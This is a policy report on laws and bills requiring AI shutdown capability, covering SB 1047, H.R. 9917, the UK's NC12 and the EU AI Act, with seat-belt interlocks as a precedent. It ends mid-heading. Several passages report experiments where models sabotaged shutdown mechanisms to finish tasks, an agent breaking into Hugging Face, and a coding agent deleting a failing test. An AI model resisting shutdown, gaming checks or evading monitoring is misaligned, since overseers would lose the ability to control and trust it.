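# Lessons from mandated safety devices for laws requiring AI shutdown capability

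## What it means to require a shutdown capability by law

A shutdown capability is the technical and organisational means to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model's training or operation on demand. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed requiring it by law, either of the companies that develop the most powerful models or of the data centres that house the computers. Similar duties existed long before computers. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) gives an example from 1893, when Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. Legislatures and regulators have since required stopping and limiting devices in cars, factories, power stations, trading firms and mobile phones. AI shutdown duties are too new to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence on how they might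 work comes from these older laws.

### What a frontier model is

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Physically, such a model is a set of files containing its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, puts the files at about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, which would fit on a consumer portable drive.

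A model's weights do nothing while they sit on a drive. To run the model, software has to load them into the memory of specialised chips, feed in a question or an instruction and compute an answer. This is called inference, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as generating outputs from an input by applying what the model learned in training. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, which makes a popular program for running models, a single copy of Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the previous type. Somebody who has the files and the chips can start a copy with one command.

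One copy of an AI model can answer many people at once, but a popular service needs many copies. The provider installs the same weights on multiple servers, often in several data centres, and software spreads incoming requests among them.

Users can access a model in two ways. They can use a hosted model over a network, through a website or a programming interface. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the weights of such a model never leave the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which anyone may download, run and train further. Any resulting copy, modified or not, is a derivative. Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3 both ways. Its release page, *Kimi K3*, provides the full weights for download and directs customers to the company's hosted service. Shutting down that service would not stop downloaded copies from running.

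### Six ways to stop one

"Shut it down" can mean at least six different things. The earliest opportunity to shut a model down is during training, which occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. The operator can halt the job, but training software normally saves snapshots of the weights in case of a crash, so a partly trained model remains on disk and somebody could resume the run. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines, suggests that developers confine large runs to specific data centres and keep a direct line to the cloud operator, whose staff could then physically shut off the hardware at the developer's request.

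Once a model is in service, the provider can stop inference. The model then produces no new output, but instructions it has already issued may still take effect.

A milder option is to leave the model running but cut off users, whether one account, one country or everyone. Contracts often provide for this. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reserves the right to suspend customers where the law prohibits the service. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a note for British businesses, warns that hosting a model in the UK does not prevent a remote cut-off. Access can also be cut quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users within hours of a US government order.

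AI agents need another kind of stop. An agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions towards a goal with little human oversight. The model inside it produces only output, such as a request to send an email. A separate program holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) and sends the email. Perez concludes that because this program is ordinary software, revoking a credential or closing an account will stop it whatever the model produces. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, already sells a product that works on this principle. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The main weakness of this approach is incomplete coverage, because a program that loses one tool may retry, find a substitute or take another route, and if somebody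 shuts down its server, it can start again on a different one.

Powering down the machines stops everything on them, including other customers' work, and may corrupt logs that investigators would want afterwards. It does not stop copies running elsewhere. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the cut-off into the chips, which would run only with a valid authorisation that somebody had to renew. Engineers would call such a chip fail-closed if it also stopped whenever the renewal system broke down.

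All five of these stops are reversible because they leave the weights intact. Deleting the weights would prevent a restart, as long as no backup, stolen copy or download exists. It would also destroy evidence of what went wrong, and one bill before Congress would require developers to preserve the weights when the government orders a stop. As a compromise, the developer can lock the weights by encrypting the files and withholding the key, or by moving them to machines with no network connection.

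None of the six undoes what an agent has already done. The messages have gone out and the payments have gone through.

### Hosted and published models

How much of this a developer can do depends mostly on whether the weights have left its hands.

| Action | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| End a training run | Yes | Its own runs only; others can train their copies further |
| Stop inference | Yes, on every server it owns or rents | Only on its own service |
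| Cut off users | Yes, from one account to all | Only customers of its own service |
| Revoke agents' credentials | Those it issued; other firms control the rest | Those it issued for its own service |
| Power down machines | Its own, or rented ones through the cloud operator | Not the machines of people who downloaded it |
| Delete or lock weights | Yes, unless a copy has leaked | Its own copies only |

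Even the middle column somewhat overstates the developer's ability to shut a system down. As Axios puts it, there is no red button and no single plug to pull, because powerful systems run across many computers. Engineers build them this way so that when a server fails, software sends its requests to another and customers notice nothing. The same redundancy makes the service harder to shut down deliberately.

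The parts of an AI system may also belong to several firms. Perez lists six places where a system can be halted: the model, the interfaces to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Control over these is spread among the model's provider, the deployer (the business that puts the model to use), the cloud operator and the electricity utility. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to its other users. If the model is stopped from answering instead, the program keeps running, and the requests it has already sent are not undone.

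A shutdown capability for a hosted model is mostly a prepared procedure. Somebody has to know where every copy runs, have the authority to access each one, and have planned the order in which to act. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a report from the German broadcaster DW, similarly describes the American idea as a company disabling or throttling several technical processes.

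A shutdown capability is harder to guarantee for a model whose weights have been published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can bypass built-in safeguards by training the model further. They could presumably also bypass a shutdown routine shipped with the weights, since whoever runs a copy controls all the software around it.

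Published models can still be stopped. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that governments can intervene because running a model at scale still takes specialised chips, which typically sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most actors can afford. Kimi K3 partly supports this argument. Hardly any household owns the sixteen such chips it needs, but companies like Lambda rent them out. In practice, the power to stop a published model has passed from its developer to whoever owns the hardware.

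### What a law has to do

A mandated safety device is equipment, or a function of equipment, that the law requires someone to install and keep working so that a machine stops, slows down or does not start when it might otherwise do harm. The law must specify what the device has to do, provide a way to verify that it does so, and enforce the requirement on people who would gain from evading it.

Even a requirement for a red stop button beside an escalator is harder to specify than it looks. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July,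 somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show whether the campaign worked, but the first shows that a working button can go unused, which a rule about hardware alone will miss.

Some machines are dangerous to stop. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the chemical release that operators wanted to prevent, so the rules require trained staff and a set shutdown sequence. For an AI model, the equivalent questions include how fast the shutdown must work, which copies it must cover, who may order it, and what happens to a hospital or power grid that depends on the model then.

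Verification is a separate problem because an emergency stop, unlike a car's brakes, may go unused for years, and nobody may discover it is broken until they need it. Engineers call this failure on demand. A regulator can accept the firm's own declaration that the device works (self-certification), require an official test, or inspect devices in use, with each option costing more than the last. An attacker may also be tampering with the safety system without anyone knowing. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

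For AI, it is easier to check that the parts of a shutdown capability exist than that they work. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. Those ratings assume a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A regulator who confirmed that a company had the technology would therefore still not know whether it worked against someone determined to defeat it.

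Whether a penalty deters neglect depends partly on its size and the chance of detection. Suppose a firm saves $10 million by neglecting a safety device and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. If the firm considers only money, a fine must exceed $100 million to deter it. An AI developer has a similar financial incentive to neglect its shutdown capability. Drills and standby staff cost money every year, a real shutdown would lose the company revenue and customers, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

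### Who bypasses the device

A bypass is any act that stops a required safety device from serving its purpose. Users, regulated firms and third parties can all be responsible. A driver might buckle the seat belt behind her back to silence the chime. Managers and engineers at Volkswagen had the company's diesel cars programmed to cheat emissions tests. A market stall might unlock stolen phones for a fee.

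It matters whether a law targets users, manufacturers or third-party sellers. Users are numerous and hard to police individually, so their compliance depends largely on whether the device annoys them. A manufacturer is easy to find and fine, but it knows its product and the official test better than the inspector does. Someone who sells a way to disable the device may have no legal duty unless the law separately bans such sales. The same roles exist in AI, where Ansari distinguishes the developer, the deployer, the end user and the person who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further for some purpose. If a model's weights are open, one person can remove a safeguard and upload the modified model for everyone else to use for free.

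An AI system may itself bypass its shutdown mechanism, a problem no earlier regulator faced. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These set-ups were artificial, but in a separate benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, models still resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16%, which made it among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour. The history of older safety devices covers the conduct of people and firms, so we can learn little from it about machines that resist shutdown.

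The most useful precedents have a documented legal duty, a documented failure or success, and evidence about what the people involved stood to gain. Seat-belt interlocks, which kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up, meet that standard, as do factory machine guards and vehicle emission controls. So do the emergency systems that shut down nuclear reactors and seal runaway oil wells, the kill switches in automated trading, and the locks on stolen phones and on routers. The selection leans towards failure because disasters and frauds produce inquiries, court records and sworn testimony, while a device that works without incident for thirty years produces far fewer records.

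## The laws and bills that would require AI shutdown

As of early December 2026, no American or British law requires developers of frontier models to be able to shut them down. California's legislature passed a bill with this requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A bill in Congress and an amendment in the British Parliament would each create such a requirement. The European Union has enacted a rule requiring some AI systems to have a "stop" button, but it covers systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing and does not apply until December 2027.

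| Text | Status | Who has to comply | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million in computing to train; operators of large computing clusters | Promptly stop training and every copy they control; cluster operators, promptly stop a customer's machines |
| Montana SB 212 | Law since 2025 | Firms that let AI control critical infrastructure | Nothing; they must write a risk management policy |
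| H.R. 9917, US Congress | In committee | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model | Stop inference, cut off all users, suspend some users, shut down |
| NC12, UK Parliament | Not adopted by the Commons; government opposed | Operators of data centres used for AI | Carry out a minister's shutdown order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Enacted; applies from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Let a human supervisor halt the system safely |

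The texts differ most over who decides on a shutdown. SB 1047 left the decision to the developer. The congressional bill and the British amendment would let a member of the government order one. The European rule gives a stop button to whoever supervises the system day to day.

### California's "full shutdown"

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), went furthest in specifying what developers would have to prepare and when. It defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers would have estimated this cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least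 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

Before training began, a developer had to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives the developer controls. Derivatives included copies combined with other software, so switching off the main chatbot while a copy kept running inside another product would not have been enough. The limit to what the developer controls matters a great deal for published weights, because other people can run their own copies. Because the definition covered only operation, a developer could have complied while keeping the weights on disk, ready to restart.

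The word "promptly" set no specific time limit. A developer that needed ten minutes for a shutdown and one that needed two days could both have argued that they complied, and a court would have had to decide whether they had, probably after something had gone wrong.

A separate clause required the developer, when enacting a full shutdown, to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on safety, public health or the economy in the state. The clause did not require a backup for a hospital or power company that had come to depend on the model, and it did not forbid a shutdown that would cause disruption.

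SB 1047 required each developer to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would enact a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request. It also had to name senior staff responsible for following the protocol and review the protocol every year. No official could order a shutdown, but the Attorney General could sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

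The bill required more checking than any later American proposal. From January 2026, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance with all these duties, including the shutdown capability. The auditor would have had to assess the developer's internal controls and list any failures in a report. Each year the chief technology officer, or somebody more senior, would also have had to sign a statement of compliance and describe whatever testing supported it. But the bill did not require anyone to test the shutdown itself, so an auditor could have reviewed the plans, interviewed the engineers and approved the developer's compliance without seeing a shutdown carried out.

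For a first violation, a developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer never built the shutdown capability and no harm followed, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction but would have struggled to collect a fine, except by arguing that a powerful model without that capability was itself an imminent threat.

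Besides the shutdown duty for developers, SB 1047 included one in section 22604 for companies that rent out computing power. It covered operators of clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed would need nearly twelve days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources training or running models under the customer's control. The operator also had to collect the customer's identity and means of payment and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The maximum penalties were much lower than those for developers, at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

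The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His veto message did not single out the shutdown duty.

### What the states enacted instead

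Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It is a transparency law, in force since January 2026, and does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

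SB 53 can still make a shutdown plan binding indirectly. A developer's published framework has to explain how the company would respond to a critical safety incident, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that wrote "we will take the model offline within an hour" would therefore have to do so, but it could reduce its obligation by writing something vaguer.

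New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same model of published frameworks and incident reports, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and also lacks a shutdown duty. Illinois's SB 315 appears to lack one as well. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new element in SB 315 is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, which restores one part of SB 1047. The sponsors of the federal bill announced it on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, stated that developers were not required to maintain a working ability to intervene. The sponsors had an incentive to describe a gap in the law, but the California and New York statutes support their claim.

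Montana's law is unusual because it purports to require a shutdown capability but contains no such requirement. SB 212, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, is mainly a "right to compute" act that limits how far the state may restrict people's use of computers. As introduced, it also had a strict section on critical infrastructure. Where an AI system controlled all or part of a facility, that section would have required the firm that deployed the system to be able to disable its control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan every year. The wording on weighing disruption before a "full shutdown" closely followed SB 1047.

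Before passing the bill, Montana's legislators replaced all this with a duty to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An operator may write the policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal rules satisfies the duty. The section sets no penalty, and an operator can comply without being able to shut anything down. The act's title still refers to requiring shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure, so anyone who relies on a list of bill titles will count Montana as a state with an AI kill switch.

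### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) is a bill that the US House of Representatives has not yet voted on. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

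The bill applies to a company only if its system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and the company, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It need not have trained the model itself, because the definition includes anyone who operates a system that incorporates a model. A firm that built a very successful product on another company's model could therefore be covered. The bill would not cover a new laboratory with a powerful model but few customers. It also exempts anyone who provides a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

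The computing test resembles California's but differs in who estimates the cost of training and at what prices. Under SB 1047, the developer made the estimate using prices at the start of training. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary makes it using "the prevailing market price", but the bill does not say as of what date. The date matters because computing gets cheaper. If a run cost $150 million and prices then halved, the same run would be valued at $75 million, and a company could argue that the law no longer covered its model, even though the model had not changed. The Secretary could prevent this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. For each update, the Secretary must consider factors including a model's capabilities and how its weights are made available.

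Also within 90 days, the Secretary must issue a rule that requires covered companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- terminate user access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down." The term presumably means more than stopping inference, which the bill lists separately. It could mean powering off the servers or taking the weights offline, but the Secretary would have to decide. None of the four items on the list clearly covers a training run, which was the first item in California's definition. Like SB 1047, the bill gives no time limit in minutes or hours.

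Throttling is optional under the bill, although Lieu's office describes the bill as requiring the ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system. In writing the rule, the Secretary only has to consider a graduated set of measures: slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department must then publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but those are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule, so companies could be required to have the capability before the standards are published.

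#### What triggers an order

The Secretary may order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident and may include any of the four listed actions. There are four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. The second is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. In the third, the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

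This trigger is both later and looser than some of the bill's supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs the bill, spoke of empowering the government to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on graduated measures that the Secretary must consider. An emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. The trigger is looser because only one of the four kinds of incident involves any harm. Models already pursue unintended goals in small ways, such as when a coding agent deletes a failing test to make a program look finished, and the definition of loss of control, read literally, could cover much of this behaviour. The requirement of proportionality would then be the main safeguard against a drastic order over a minor fault.

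Under the bill, nothing that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, in a controlled setting, to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is reasonable because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and having to report every alarming test result would discourage testing. But as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsors cite that breach in support of the bill, but it is at least doubtful that the bill would have covered it.

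#### Checking, appeals and penalties

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. A company that received an emergency order would have to act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review, and send Congress a report on the incident.

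All of this checking happens after an order. The House bill requires no audit, drill or certificate beforehand, so a company might not have to show that it can stop its model until there is an emergency. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and open investigations at any time, and could use these powers to examine a company's preparations, but the bill doesn't require this.

A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of an order, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and an unanswered request counts as refused. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. If a mistaken order shut down a company's main product for a week, no one outside the department would have ruled on the order by then unless the court moved unusually fast, and the bill does not provide for compensation.

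The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. The Secretary can impose either only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must weigh factors such as culpability, past violations and good faith. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of penalties at the top rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not make a penalty depend on harm.

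One generous exception is that a minor violation, or "a technical defect that results in a violation", does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The word "minor" does not obviously apply to the technical defect. If a shutdown mechanism failed because of a software fault, and the company fixed the fault in that time, it could argue that it never broke the law. Since the clause applies to the whole section, the company might even make that argument about a failure during an emergency.

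Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November 2026 that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu's position improved on November 18, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. He wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress convenes in January. If it has not passed by then, it will lapse and he would have to introduce it again.

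The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's summary of the bill does not list shutdown among these areas, so a state might still be able to impose a shutdown duty like SB 1047's, though without the accompanying audit. Trahan has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

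### Britain's last-resort powers

British legislators have approached AI shutdown through data centres. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security duties of essential services and extends them to large data centres. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding new clause 12 (NC12), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), to the bill. By June 3 the clause had eleven other sponsors, most of them Labour but including two Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

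NC12 would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State (the responsible cabinet minister) the power to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, but it limits the power to defined emergencies. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important network and information systems have been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American bill, NC12 would let the government act before the worst of the harm. But because it requires a compromised network, it would not cover a model that was deceiving its developers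 without having broken into anything.

The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a training cluster would seem to fall outside this definition, even though the clause expressly places duties on data centres used for training.

Those duties are the most practical part of NC12. If ministers make regulations under the clause, the regulations must require data centre operators to:

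- have the technical equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- provide secure channels for receiving the minister's orders;
- hold regular emergency exercises, to check that an order can arrive safely and that staff can act on it;
- go through a review, with incident reporting and measures against a repeat, before they resume operations.

Of the other texts, only the Montana bill as introduced requires anyone to rehearse a shutdown. NC12 does not specify how often the exercises must take place, whether an inspector would attend, whether a real machine would have to be switched off, or how quickly a shutdown must be completed. The regulations would have to fill in these details, but the clause provides only that regulations "may" confer the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have let NC12 become law and then never used it.

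Failing to meet the requirements would be a criminal offence, with the punishment unspecified. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. Parliament would get a report within seven days of any shutdown direction, and the minister would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate.

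#### What Parliament did with it

The Commons debated NC12 on June 16, 2026, along with many other proposed changes. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel began from the point that the British government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain. MPs never voted on his clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day, on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile states and limits on sharing information with foreign authorities. The government won all three, and the bill passed its third reading without a division.

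The idea came up again in the House of Lords, where the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists committee sittings on September 1 and 3. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment there. ControlAI, an advocacy group that also supports the American bill, backed him and Sobel. Clement-Jones also put his name to a more basic amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included generative AI models.

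The government rejected the kill switch within days. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, agreed that an emergency switch in Britain would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related complaint that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

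The Cabinet Office's objection to NC12, that a British order would not end a model's existence, is correct but weaker than it seems. The clause concerns an AI system in a data centre that is helping to bring down essential services. Switching off servers near London is useful if the attack is coming from them, even if copies of the model survive in Virginia, but the clause is no help against an attack coming from Virginia. Its value therefore depends on how much of the AI that could threaten Britain runs in Britain, and neither side gave a figure.

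Part 4 of the government's own bill already provides part of what Sobel wanted. It lets ministers give directions in the interests of national security, and these could presumably include an order to switch something off. NC12 would add the equipment, channels and exercises needed for such an order to work.

The Lords considered the bill in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote and a single objection blocks an amendment. Because the government opposed the kill switch, it could not have entered the bill at that stage. In October ministers put forward their own AI clause. According to Telecompaper, in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause aims to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary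 by Smith (2026), argues that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would not require anyone to maintain an off switch. The next major vote on the bill was due on November 24, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Lords and MPs can still press for a shutdown clause against the government's wishes, but the BBC judged such a clause unlikely to become law.

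### The European stop button

The stop requirement in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes from product safety. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 4(e), the provider must supply the system so that the person assigned to oversee it can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

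The words "safe state" require the provider to work out in advance how the system can stop without anybody getting hurt, which the American texts leave to the developer's or the Secretary's judgement. When somebody presses the button on an AI system that balances an electricity network, for example, the system may have to hand control back to a human operator or hold its last setting rather than simply switch off. However, the measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

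The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what people use it for. It lists areas that include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing and border control, and it adds AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety rules. A frontier model on its own is not on the list. If a company builds one into software that ranks job applicants, that software needs a way to stop, but stopping it leaves the model running for everyone else.

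In most of the listed areas the Act relies on self-certification, though national authorities can inspect later. A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should make it less likely that a working stop button goes unused, as one did on the escalator at Davis station.

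The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which cover risk assessment, incident reporting and security but do not require a stop button. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. Like the American and British proposals, this gives a public authority a say over whether a model stays available, but no article requires the provider to have a tested way to withdraw it quickly.

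Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

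## Seat-belt interlocks and factory machine guards: devices defeated by their users

An interlock prevents a machine from running until a safety condition is met. From August 1973, American regulators required almost every new car to have one that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had put on their seat belts. Belt use roughly doubled, but about a third of owners disabled the device, and in October 1974 Congress banned the requirement. Factory machines have interlocks too, usually on the guards around moving parts, and workers often defeat them. No legislature has responded by abolishing machine guards, and engineers have tried to find out why workers defeat the interlocks and to remove those reasons through design.

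### Why regulators chose an interlock

The United States has required front lap and shoulder belts in new cars since 1968, but few people wore them at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that Congress requested, cites a survey of 1968 to 1971 models in which 9% to 16% of drivers wore the lap belt alone and 1% to 6% wore both belts. Public education had not helped much. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the federal government, reports that belts could have prevented an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 traffic deaths in 1972.

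The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for cars, preferred devices that needed no cooperation from the driver, such as air bags. Technical and political obstacles delayed these. From January 1972, NHTSA let manufacturers instead install a flashing light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if anyone in the front seat was unbelted. Nearly all manufacturers chose this option. Drivers soon found that they could permanently silence the buzzer by leaving the belt pulled out, because the sensor could not distinguish this from a belt in use.

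NHTSA meant the interlock as a stopgap until air bags were ready, and designed it to close this loophole. One sensor detected weight on the seat, and another detected whether the occupant had latched the belt or pulled it more than four inches out of its reel. A logic circuit let the starter motor turn only if the driver sat down before doing either, since a belt that was already fastened was probably not around the driver. A front passenger had to follow the same sequence. The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry publication, recounts that Ford's engineers tested the device with consumers, saw a large rise in belt use and took the idea to the company's president, Lee Iacocca.

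The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded before the mandate, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, 49% or 51% in cars with a buzzer, depending on the type, and 56% in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

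Rental cars were a poor guide to what owners would do, since few people tamper with a car they will soon return. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had already studied the buzzer in privately owned cars and found no significant effect. The agency therefore had some warning before the rule took effect that owners would resist.

### Belt use in the interlock cars

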